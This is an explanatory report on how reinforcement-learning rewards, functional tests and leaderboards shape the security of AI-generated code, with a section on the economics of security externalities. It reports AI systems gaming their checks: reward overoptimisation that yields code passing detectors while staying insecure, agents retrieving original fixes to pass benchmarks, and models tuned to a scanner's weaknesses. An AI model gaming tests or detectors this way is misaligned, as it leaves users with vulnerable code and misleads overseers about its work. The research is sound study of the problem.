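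After training with the security score removed from the reward, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote secure code 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% before any training, which bears on the earlier question of indifference. The researchers conclude that models already have latent knowledge of secure programming and that suitable rewards are "sufficient to elicit it". The gains show that some of this knowledge is there, but even with the full reward the model wrote secure code only 54.0% of the time, so either much of the knowledge is missing or the reward did not bring it out.

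### Tasks that give the security score nothing to do

Training responds to differences in reward, so a security score has no effect when every program receives the same one. Sijwali and Saha (2026) encountered this problem in *SecureCodeRL*. Their reward gave 60% of the weight to function and 40% to security, which they measured with the Python scanner Bandit. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming contest problems and tested several versions of it on 20 prompts each.

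Bandit found no flaws in any of the programs, so every answer received the full security score. The average reward for each version was 0.40 or 0.41, nearly all of it from the security term. Contest programs read some numbers and print others, so they offer few opportunities for the flaws that Bandit recognises.

SecureCodeRL's more useful contribution is partial credit in the functional score, which can also be too uniform. If almost every program fails its tests, almost every program earns 0 and the model has little to learn from. Sijwali and Saha therefore also rewarded valid syntax, running without an error and printing some output. The best version still passed a test on only one of the 20 prompts, so the study shows that the system runs but not that the reward improves security.

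### How FALCON scores security

A detector that reads source code may reward programs whose flaws it cannot see. Le and colleagues developed a framework called FALCON to score what a program does under attack instead. It has three parts:

1. A language model acts as the attacker. It writes short scripts, called probes, that run the program on hostile input, but it does not say what the correct result would be.
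2. Automatic checks throw out misleading probes. A probe might replace the function it is supposed to attack, for example, or open a forbidden file itself and then report a leak.
3. A verifier examines the record of each remaining run. It looks first for crashes and then for 21 signs of a successful attack, such as hostile text reaching a system command. A language model can judge the unclear cases.

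For reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues used only the fixed rules, which had proved highly accurate on recorded attacks. The security score is 0 if a probe causes an observed violation and 1 otherwise, even if no probe worked. They chose this because frequent false alarms would penalise correct code and teach the model to add needless defences. The drawback is that a program like the third log function in the table above scores 1 whenever the attacker does not try the right attack.

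### Reward overoptimisation in FALCON's training experiment

Le and colleagues compared six security scores, each with the same functional score and λ = 0.5. Three came from REAL's static analyser, FALCON, and *SecCodePRM* (2026), a learned model that judges code step by step as it is written. The other three were the averages of each possible pair of these scores.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks, with three training runs for each setting. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of programs for each task, here eight. GRPO reinforces programs that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. The final test used 164 other tasks and graded the programs with the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which were not used in any reward.

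| Security score used in training | func-sec@1, 3B model | func-sec@1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM and REAL | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Each of the six settings steadily raised its own training reward, so a developer watching only that number would have judged all six successful. In the smaller model, however, the rewards based on REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising while the share of programs that were both secure and working began to fall. This is reward overoptimisation, where a score keeps improving after the quality it was meant to measure has stalled or declined. The model had presumably learned to write code that passed the detector without removing the flaw.

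The comparison also casts doubt on REAL's original figures. Yao and colleagues reported that 60.4% of their 3-billion-parameter model's programs worked and had no alert. Le and colleagues used the same kind of reward with a different training algorithm and found that 38.8% worked and passed the security tests. The corresponding figures at 7 billion parameters are much closer, at 61.6% and 57.1%.

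Combining two detectors helped only if one of them was FALCON. A working program earns 0.75 if only one detector in the pair catches its flaw, and the full reward only if both miss it. REAL and SecCodePRM both analyse source code and may often miss the same flaws, whereas FALCON can catch some that both miss. FALCON worked better with SecCodePRM in the larger model and with REAL in the smaller one, so the results do not favour either partner.

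The experiment has two important gaps. First, none of the six settings used functional tests alone, so the experiment compares security scores with each other but does not measure how much any of them adds to functional tests. Second, to save time, Le and colleagues had a model write the probes once, after reading the untrained models' solutions, and reused them throughout training. They acknowledge that a model could learn to resist those particular attacks. The held-out tests provide some protection against this, but they cover the same kinds of task.

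### Building security tests for agents

Scoring agents in the same way is harder, because somebody has to prepare a whole project, a task and a set of attacks. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) notes that reliable signals from running code are often unavailable or weak when the task is to find or repair a vulnerability. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated much of the preparation of such tasks and produced 679 of them from 344 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, covering 177 types of weakness.

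AuraForge starts with a vulnerability that a project has fixed. A language model writes what must never happen, lists different ways an attacker might make it happen, and then writes tests that try them. Like CWEval's tests, these check for the effect of the attack rather than a particular fix. AuraForge keeps a set of tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

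The researchers compared these tests with ones that the projects' own programmers had written, using 2,450 working solutions by two models. Both kinds caught more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions. But the human-written tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for AuraForge's, mostly because they demanded some detail of the original repair. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected all of them. As a reward, those tests would give every solution a security score of 0 and so teach nothing about security. (Where the two sets of tests agreed, the researchers assumed that both were right, so any mistakes they shared would not appear in these rates.)

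A reward for passing tests could also encourage agents to look up existing fixes, as some did on SusVibes. Agents retrieved the original code in 16% of 5,174 attempts at that benchmark in which the projects' history and the internet were available. AuraForge therefore blocks the same routes that the Last Secure Code Benchmark blocks.

Wang and colleagues used the tests to select successful solutions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate them. They have not yet used the tests as rewards. On SusVibes, the share of tasks with a working solution rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share with a solution that was also secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Most of the gain in secure solutions came from better programming in general, since the percentage of working solutions that were secure rose only from about 16% to 21%. That percentage reached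 22% with the smaller set of human-written tests, so the better tests had no clear advantage on this measure in Python, but they did on a set of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks.

### When no attempt is secure

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, did apply reinforcement learning to agents, using a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A solution earns 1 if it passes both sets of tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests, and −0.5 if it fails both. Failing to produce a usable change earns −0.75 or −1. Training again uses GRPO with eight attempts at each task, and adjusts the model according to each attempt's advantage:

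advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are secure and the other six work but are insecure, the average reward is 0.625. The secure attempts have an advantage of about +1.73 and the insecure ones about −0.58, so training moves the model towards security. If instead four attempts work but are insecure and the other four fail both sets of tests, the average is 0 and the insecure attempts have an advantage of +1. Training now reinforces the same insecure program, even though its reward is still 0.5. On any task where the model never writes a secure solution, a two-part reward therefore acts like a purely functional one.

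This is a serious problem for agents, which rarely produce secure solutions on benchmarks such as SusVibes. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on secure code and on examples of planning for security risks and writing security tests. They also tried replacing the reward with hints. They gave a second copy of the model a description of the vulnerability and trained the agent to match that copy's token probabilities on the agent's own attempts. This provides feedback even if every attempt is insecure.

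On two sets of validation tasks, the version trained with rewards solved 9.8 percentage points more tasks on average than the original model. The version trained with hints produced working, secure solutions on 8.2 points more tasks. Both gains include the effect of fine-tuning. The version trained with hints had a lower overall share of working solutions than the fine-tuned model it started from. The researchers recommend rewards for models that already succeed fairly often, and hints for those that do not.

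Focusing on individual tokens, as LPO does in preference training, also makes feedback more specific. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) gives extra reward to tokens that form a secure pattern and lowers the whole program's score if it contains a vulnerability.

### What companies disclose

The leading companies publish little about how they score code in training. Alibaba's Qwen Team gives one of the more detailed accounts in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team created about 800,000 programming tasks with tests that determine whether an agent has succeeded. It made many of these tasks by inserting a bug into an existing project, and kept each one only if the project's tests then failed. This method could not produce a task about a missing security protection unless an existing test covered it.

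For one source of fine-tuning data, the Qwen team filtered answers to coding questions for "functional correctness and security". But for web development, where many vulnerabilities arise, the team's stated requirements for good training data were that a page look right, work and, in some cases, satisfy artistic taste.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists kinds of work on which the company trained the model, including proposing changes to projects, reviewing code and building user interfaces. Code review can include looking for vulnerabilities, but the list does not show how OpenAI scored these tasks. The benchmarks that companies publish are not much more informative. Endor Labs observes that the security results in Anthropic's launch material for Claude Fable 5 mostly measure offensive skills, such as reproducing and exploiting vulnerabilities, rather than whether the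 model writes safe code. No leading company appears to have published how much weight its coding rewards give to security.

Outsiders have to rely on small open models instead. Apart from SecureVibe's, all the models trained in these experiments had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might write secure solutions more often, which would give a security reward more to reinforce, but they might also be better at finding programs that satisfy a faulty detector. FALCON's advantage over REAL's analyser did not shrink between the 3-billion-parameter model (10.5 points) and the 7-billion-parameter model (11.6 points), but both are far smaller than the models that write most AI-generated code.

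## What functional tests and leaderboards reward

A benchmark score can affect the security of AI-written code even if no model trains on it. Developers usually compare the scores of several candidate versions of a model before a release. Buyers use published scores to choose between products, and coding agents revise their code until it passes tests. Most of these scores and tests measure only whether the code works.

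Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. Version A solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark, and 40% of its working solutions contain a vulnerability. Version B solves 72%, and 60% of its working solutions contain one. B scores two points higher on a functional leaderboard, but A produces working, secure code on 42% of the tasks, compared with 29% for B. A developer who releases B for its higher score has made users' code less safe without changing anything in training. Choosing by score would do no harm if the version that programs better also wrote safer code, so the risk depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated.

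Buyers see similar figures in the press. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the models' prices and their results on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, and Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work.

### What SWE-bench checks

SWE-bench, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of GitHub issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests), each paired with the code change that resolved it. Its test set has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, and its training set has about 19,000 from 37 projects.

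The model receives an issue and the project as it was before the issue was fixed, and has to write a patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch to a copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old version and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other already passes and should still pass, which helps catch patches that break something else. A patch counts as a success only if it passes both groups.

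Suppose an issue asks for the date in every log entry. An agent rewrites the log function to add it but drops the line that removes line breaks. The new tests check for the date. An older test would reveal the lost protection only if it logged a message with a line break, and a project that never had the protection is unlikely to have such a test. Unless the issue concerns security, a safe patch and an unsafe one therefore usually get the same score.

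The tests also measure function imperfectly. Reviewers preparing SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of the test set, marked 1,160 of the 2,294 tasks for unclear descriptions, problematic tests or other faults.

### Vulnerabilities in SWE-bench patches

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) measured how often patches for these issues introduce vulnerabilities. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 write patches for all 21,294 issues and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano write patches for the test set. They also collected public test-set patches by four agents, three of which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and the developers' own patches. They filtered the results in three steps:

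1. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on each changed file before and after the patch, and counted only new alerts.
2. They kept a file's alerts only if at least two of the three tools had raised new ones in it.
3. One researcher read each remaining alert and discarded false alarms, along with flaws in test files and temporary scripts.

The last column of the table divides the number of affected issues by the number in the set.

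| Source of the patches | Issues in the set | Left after step 2 | Confirmed by hand | Issues affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 185 | 135 | 131 | 0.62% |
| Developers | 21,294 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 0.06% |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 195 | 44 | 11 | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 0.35% |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 54 | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
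| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers | 2,294 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |

Vulnerabilities were rare on these tasks. Even Llama introduced a confirmed vulnerability in fewer than one issue in 150, whereas about 70% of agents' working solutions on SusVibes were insecure. Unlike the features chosen for SusVibes, many SWE-bench issues are ordinary bugs whose fixes give an attacker nothing to exploit. Except for OpenHands, the agents' vulnerability counts are also too close to the developers' to show a difference.

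The counts probably miss some flaws. When Sajadi and colleagues re-read 60 of the alerts that only one tool had raised, they found six genuine insecure patterns, four of them in developers' patches. This matters for the comparison between Llama and the developers, because step 2 discarded more than 1,200 alerts for each. If 2% of those were real, Llama's total would rise to about 160 and the developers' to about 40, so an elevenfold difference would become a fourfold one. (The sample is too small to show whether 2% is realistic, and the paper's counts for the individual tools do not add up to its totals.)

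Some of the confirmed cases may be harmless in practice, because the researchers assumed that an attacker could control the input to any function and looked for protections only inside that function. Llama also had to write out complete files instead of editing a few lines, which gave it more chances to drop an existing protection than an agent would normally have.

The study covers all patches, but the four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, and it does not report how many of the vulnerable patches were among those that succeeded. That is the most important number for leaderboards. According to the study, functional tests are unlikely to catch these flaws. This is plausible, but many of the vulnerable patches may have failed SWE-bench's tests for other reasons.

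OpenHands had by far the most confirmed vulnerabilities of the four agents, but 35 of its 44 came from three issues. One of its patches was more than 500,000 lines long. Of the 195 alerts left after step 2, 75 were in packages and tools that OpenHands left in the project, and another 35 were in scripts it wrote to reproduce a bug. SWE-bench doesn't penalize agents for leaving such files behind as long as the tests pass.

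In one Django issue, a validation check produced a faulty database query because it included an instruction to sort the results. The developers removed the sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands bypassed Django's query system and assembled the query as text, with this line for each field:

```python
conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")
```

The `%s` keeps the user's value separate from the query, but the code inserts the field name directly into it. If an application let outsiders influence field names, an attacker could rewrite the query. Django's own system normally prevents this, and the developers' shorter fix kept that protection.

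### Omission, introduction and inadequacy

Working repairs are unsafe much more often on tasks where security matters. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied what they call silent failures, in which an agent's code passes the functional checks but still contains a vulnerability. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. 85 of the tasks came from SecurityEval and 65 from CVEfixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their repairs. The CVEfixes prompts named the flaw to repair.

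Of 1,030 valid attempts, 252 passed the functional checks but drew a warning from Bandit or from a set of pattern-matching rules. Manual review confirmed 170 of these, about one attempt in six. The researchers sorted them into three kinds:

| Kind | Cases | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | Left out a necessary protection | Added a length check but still ran outside input as a system command |
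| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | Created a flaw that the original code did not have | Wrote a secret signing key into the program |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | Added a protection that does not work | Checked a file path by comparing text, without working out where the path leads |

Inadequate protections may be the hardest kind of flaw for a human reader to spot, because the code visibly contains a defence. Bai and colleagues also rate them as the most exploitable kind, but they did not test this by attacking the programs. Their rating mainly adds points when a patch contains both outside input and a dangerous function.

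Four of the frameworks divide the work among agents with different roles. In one task, the planning agent did not mention that users should be able to open files only in a particular folder. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking that it was functionally complete. A reviewer let the flaw through in at least 87 of the 115 silent failures from these frameworks. The study includes only flaws that remained in the final code, though, so it can't show how many others the reviewers caught.

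The multi-agent frameworks failed silently in about 19% of their attempts, compared with about 12% for the three single-agent ones. Some multi-agent frameworks also wrote configuration files and build scripts, which gave them more places to introduce a flaw.

The one-in-six rate is not a reliable estimate for current agents, because it comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The functional checks also varied in strictness, since they covered imports, code structure and whatever tests were available. The split between the three kinds is also not a reliable general estimate, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find patterns that were rare in the earlier ones.

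### Tests as feedback for agents

Functional tests can also influence code while an agent is writing it. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, one model's programs became easier to attack when the agent had tests. The experiment covered 15 models and four kinds of network software. Each model wrote up to three programs of each kind in three settings. In the first, it had a functional description but no tests and no way to run its code. In the second, it could run its code and had five to eight functional tests. The third added a full security specification. The table shows the median share of attacks that succeeded, with the range across models in brackets.

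| Software | No tests | Functional tests | Tests and security specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 24% (10–33%) | 26% (15–37%) | 15% (11–23%) |
| Packet reassembly | 2% (0–9%) | 0% (0–88%) | 0% (0–19%) |
| HTTP forwarder | 0% (0–25%) | 0% (0–42%) | 0% (0–25%) |
| Firewall | 0% (0–0%) | 0% (0–17%) | 0% (0–0%) |

MiniMax-2.5, the model that did worse with tests, faced only four attacks on each of its three HTTP programs per setting. Of those 12 attacks, 3 succeeded without tests (25%) and 5 succeeded with them (42%). Adding the security specification brought the number back to 3. A difference of two could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.67 by Fisher's exact test). The median HTTP program resisted every attack in all three settings, so the result does not show that tests generally make code less secure.

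The researchers suspect that the extra attacks resulted from repairs the agent made to pass the tests. Every program written with tests passed them the first time the researchers checked, so the agent must have made any such repairs earlier, while running the tests itself. The researchers did not link the extra attacks to a particular change.

The evidence is stronger for Kimi-2.6 on packet reassembly. Networks often split a large message into fragments, and an attacker can send overlapping fragments that different programs reconstruct into different messages. A safe program discards the whole message. The instructions in every setting included this rule, but Kimi-2.6's programs in the second setting just sorted the fragments and joined them. They passed all the functional tests, and 22 of 25 attacks succeeded. Without tests, no more than 9% of attacks succeeded against any model's programs.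 When Kimi-2.6 had both the tests and the full security specification, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. With three programs per setting, these results show that a large effect is possible but not how common it is.

The DNS programs show how a test can reward meeting only half of a requirement. A DNS resolver looks up the internet address for a name and stores the answer for as long as the answer specifies. An attacker can specify an extremely long time to keep a bad answer in use, so the security specification required a maximum. The tests checked that the program stored answers for the specified time, but not that it enforced a maximum. Half of the 14 models that produced a DNS program wrote at least one that stored the answer for as long as the attacker specified. When the models acted as the resolver in a conversation, 14 of 15 handled the same attack correctly.

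### What developers report at release

Buyers could rely less on functional scores if model developers published how often their models write vulnerable code. But the security results that developers highlight mostly measure how well models can attack software. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, for example, it reported scores on two tests of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%.

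Documents for the next version have the same emphasis. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on cybersecurity capabilities, which includes the tests OpenAI uses to decide whether the model's capabilities have reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has one heading about "cleaner code style" and another about cybersecurity capabilities.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promotes improvements in coding and describes cybersecurity safeguards meant to prevent misuse. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the topics of the accompanying system card include cyber capabilities and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of an agent.

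Companies have good reason to measure how well their models can carry out cyberattacks, because criminals could use that skill. But none of these headline results shows what share of a model's own programs an attacker could exploit. That figure may appear deeper in the documents, where few buyers would look.

### Whether better programming brings better security

One argument for using functional scores as a guide to security is that models will write safer code as they become better programmers. Some recent results support this. In June 2026, Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on its own version of SusVibes and found that 59.8% of solutions worked and 19.0% both worked and were secure. In November, the figures for Fable 5.2 were 64.8% and 36.9% (Endor Labs, *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*). The share of working solutions that were secure rose from about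 32% to 57% in five months, while the share of all solutions that worked rose by only 5 percentage points.

Part of that rise may be due to scoring changes, since Endor Labs has removed some tasks from the total. The latest upgrade, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, left the score for working, secure solutions at 36.9%, although Anthropic claimed large improvements in coding. Fable 5.2 did cost 72% less to run on the benchmark and took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, down from 7.2.

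The network experiment helps explain why greater ability might reduce some flaws but not others. When given the full specification, 10 of 14 models resisted every attack on packet reassembly. Kimi-3 was among them, unlike Kimi-2.6, and the failure rate fell from 19% for MiniMax-2.5 to 4% for MiniMax-3. The newer models in these two families were better at applying written rules.

They did no better at supplying a rule that the security specification left out. A DNS resolver can randomise the capital letters in the name it asks about, for example `eXamPLe.cOm`, and accept only a reply with the same pattern, which a forger would have to guess. When the researchers asked the models to list the checks a resolver needs, 13 of 14 mentioned this one. Yet all 42 of their programs lacked it, including those by Claude Fable 5.1. (It is an optional defence, so leaving it out is less serious than omitting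 a basic check.)

The researchers then added one paragraph to the specification asking for the check, and successful attacks fell from 42 out of 42 to 13 out of 38. Five models now resisted every time, but Kimi-2.6 and MiniMax-2.5 still failed every time. Ability seems to determine whether a model can carry out a security requirement it is given, and less often whether it adds one unprompted.

Being good at exploiting flaws doesn't guarantee secure code either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench but wrote working, secure code for only 24.7% of the tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The scores aren't directly comparable, because ExploitBench supplies a known flaw, while a programmer has to anticipate an unknown one. Still, a model that can exploit so many flaws presumably understands a good deal about how they work.

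### Gaming a security leaderboard

If functional ability is an unreliable guide to security, leaderboards could rank models by security as well. Endor Labs already does this. It lets agents use the functional tests while they work but keeps the security tests hidden.

Even with hidden tests, an agent can pass by remembering the original repair, and Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions for this reason. Endor Labs has stopped counting some tasks but keeps some of them as traps. When an agent passes one, Endor Labs looks more closely at how it arrived at its answer. It also examines the order of the agent's edits, because an agent may write the original repair first and then change it enough that the final code looks independent.

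Discounting remembered repairs makes the scores harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 might have solved some of the 63 tasks securely without remembering the repair, so its unchanged score is weak evidence that it writes no safer code than Fable 5.1. Endor Labs also has to judge what counts as remembering, and it sells security products to the developers who read its rankings.

Developers could also tune a model to the weaknesses that a leaderboard covers, or to the scanner that grades it. Training experiments have already produced models whose code passed a detector's checks while becoming less secure. A high rank would then give buyers false confidence, which could be worse than having no rank.

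New tasks reduce the risk that a model has already seen the flaws it is tested on. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra might have seen the vulnerabilities in older tests of attack skill, so it built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the preceding three months. A secure-coding leaderboard could also use recent flaws, but somebody would have to write and check new security tests for each round, and scores from different rounds would be harder to compare. Functional leaderboards are open to the same kinds of gaming, and they give a developer no credit for having the safer of two models that both produce working code.

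## The economics of unpriced security costs

Secure code usually takes longer to produce than code that only works, and the person who saves time by skipping security is often not the one an attack would harm. A programmer who accepts an agent's code without reading it gets a finished feature the same afternoon. Any vulnerability in it has no visible effect until someone exploits it, perhaps years later, and the victims may be customers who had no say in choosing the model or the code.

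### A review that pays for everyone except the buyer

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. In an example with invented numbers, a firm wants to add a feature to its online shop, and a security review would cost $10,000, including the cost of the delay. Without the review, there is a 5% chance that an attacker will exploit a flaw the review would have caught.

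| | Firm | Customers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if an attack succeeds | $80,000 | $600,000 | $680,000 |
| Expected loss without the review (5%) | $4,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| Cost of the review | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Net gain from the review | −$6,000 | +$30,000 | +$24,000 |

The review's benefit to everyone combined is more than three times its cost, but the firm loses $6,000 by paying for it, so a well-informed firm that cares only about profit will skip it. Making the firm bear a little over a fifth of its customers' losses, or $120,000, would be enough to change its decision. The firm would then have $200,000 at stake, including its own $80,000 loss, and 5% of that is $10,000, the cost of the review.

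Firms bear some of the cost of a breach themselves. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites an average cost of $4.88 million to a business that suffers a data breach, and argues that this far exceeds the cost to any individual consumer. That gives a large company a serious incentive to prevent breaches. But the size of the externality depends on consumers' combined losses, and a breach can affect millions of them.

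The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI in general. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Vulnerabilities in generated code are a good example of such harms, but the argument does not include an estimate of the size of the effect for code.

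### Hidden quality and moral hazard

Buyers can't easily reward secure software if they can't recognise it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) illustrates this problem with used cars. Suppose half the cars are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will offer about $1,500 for a car of unknown quality. Owners of good cars refuse that price and leave the market, so buyers learn to expect bad cars and offer $1,000. Good cars go unsold even though some people would happily pay for them.

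Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that software buyers won't pay extra for security because they have little reason to believe vendors who claim their products are secure. Musser adds that users of commercial software usually don't receive the source code, so even an expert customer can't inspect it.

The buyer of an AI coding tool can see all the source code it writes but often cannot tell how secure that code is. Even professional developers often fail to recognise insecure code, as in Mousavi and colleagues' trial. They would presumably find it no easier to tell which of two tools writes safer code, whereas anyone can see which one is faster.

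Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Kenneth Arrow discussed it in a 1963 paper on medical insurance. Anderson and Moore give an example from banking. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

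These problems need different remedies. A trustworthy security rating would help a buyer who wants safe software for their own use. It would help much less in the online shop example, because the firm already knows the risk and still gains by skipping the review.

### Who could prevent a flaw most cheaply

Legal economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Several parties handle AI-written code before it reaches a user, and which of them could prevent a flaw at the lowest cost depends on the flaw.

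The model developer can affect the most programs. If a company trained its model to write code that removes line breaks from logged messages, every program the model later wrote would benefit, even if the user didn't know what log injection is. But the company sells speed and capability, which customers notice, and pays little when an attacker exploits a program that a customer built. It also can't know the purpose of every program, so it couldn't list in advance which files a particular server must refuse to read.

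A tool vendor, which builds the coding agent around the model, could run a security check on every change by default, but this would mean slower results or higher computing bills, as with the extra security steps in Kabanov's study. A vendor that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computation itself, and its customers may notice only that the agent has become slow.

The software firm that publishes the program knows who its users are and what each may see, so it is usually best placed to prevent access-control flaws. It can also refuse to release the code. The firm suffers some of the damage from a successful attack, so it has a stronger incentive to prevent flaws than the model developer or the tool vendor, but as the example shows, this incentive may not be enough.

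Open-source maintainers can sometimes protect more people with a few hours' work than anyone else can. Changing a library's default from an unsafe way of reading YAML to a safe one would protect even programs whose developers gave no thought to the risk. But maintainers often work unpaid, and almost all of the benefit goes to strangers. A mistake can do equally widespread damage. Musser describes a vulnerability found in 2021 in Log4j, a free logging library that as many as 93% of cloud servers used. One US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, roughly 16 years of work for one person.

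End users have the most to lose from insecure code but can do the least about it. They can install updates or stop using a product, but they can't repair code they never see. Some people who build applications with AI are in the same position because they couldn't judge the code even if they read it.

Model developers can probably prevent simple, recurring omissions at the lowest cost, while the firm that publishes an application is better placed to enforce the rules specific to that application. This judgement is based on the kinds of flaw that models produce, as nobody appears to have compared the costs directly.

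### Whether customers would pay for a safer model

A model developer might still invest in safety if its business customers were willing to pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines this with a mathematical model of one AI provider that supplies several competing firms. The firms pay for any accidents, and the provider does not. Events happen in this order:

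1. The provider decides how much to invest in the safety of its AI model.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee for access to it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's costs per unit of output are *a* + *b*/*s*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI model, *b* measures how much accidents cost the firm, *s* is the total safety effort, and β determines how quickly that effort reduces costs. If the provider contributes effort *n* and the firm adds effort *k*, then *s* = *k* + *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general training fits each firm's task imperfectly.

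Each firm then does best by topping up the total to a target, *T*:

*k* = max(0, *T* − *n*^ρ), where *T* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

*A* is the effect of the firm's costs on its profit, and λ is the price of a unit of effort. Suppose the target for total safety is 100. If the provider's work is worth 40 to the firm, the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the firm cuts its own to 30. Total safety stays at 100 unless the provider contributes more than that.

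The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the value its work creates for the firms. With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, the formulas imply that the provider makes only about a quarter of the effort that would maximise everyone's combined profit, as long as the firms are still topping up. All the firms would gain by paying for more, but each negotiates alone. While the firms make up the difference themselves, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't reduce safety. It does reduce safety when the best contribution from the provider would have exceeded the firms' target.

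Tsoy also finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a firm with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. This does not show that competition produces enough safety, because the main comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which is the externality in the online shop example.

The theory concerns errors that customers tend to notice, such as toxic language or bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. A vulnerability that stays hidden for years costs the firm less, which corresponds to a smaller *b*. With β = 1, a firm that bears a quarter of the cost makes half the effort. Tsoy derived the results mathematically and did not test them against data, but they give a reason to doubt that business customers will demand secure code on behalf of their products' users.

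In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the firms' total safety changes their investment only if it exceeds the target they had already chosen. Fines for accidents raise *b* and therefore the target. Both measures reduce profits, and a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost public money. These results assume that the authorities can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly, which would be difficult for vulnerabilities.

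### Paying programmers for fewer alerts

A firm that wants secure code also has to persuade its programmers to spend time on it. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for this on 84 students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Over a semester, each team built a multiplayer game with an Android app and a server. The students earned grade points rather than money, although the paper's subtitle mentions micropayments.

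Eight teams could earn bonus points for improving their results from three code scanners. The other six could earn the same number for improving general code quality. The maximum was 20 points on top of a possible 200, enough to raise a student's final mark by one grade. Both groups received the same security reports. For each of the last two of the three project stages, the security bonus was:

bonus = 10 × (1 − new alerts per line / old alerts per line)

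A team whose alerts per line had risen received nothing. Teams with the security bonus had a median of 5 alerts per 100 lines, compared with 8 for the others, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.034). Rass and colleagues conclude that the reward made the code measurably more secure.

Their other results make this doubtful. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the project stage and for whether the code belonged to the app or the server. Their figures also imply that the teams with the security bonus already had about 69% fewer alerts in their server code at the end of the first stage, which carried no bonus. Those teams may have been preparing for the later stages, or they may simply have been better.

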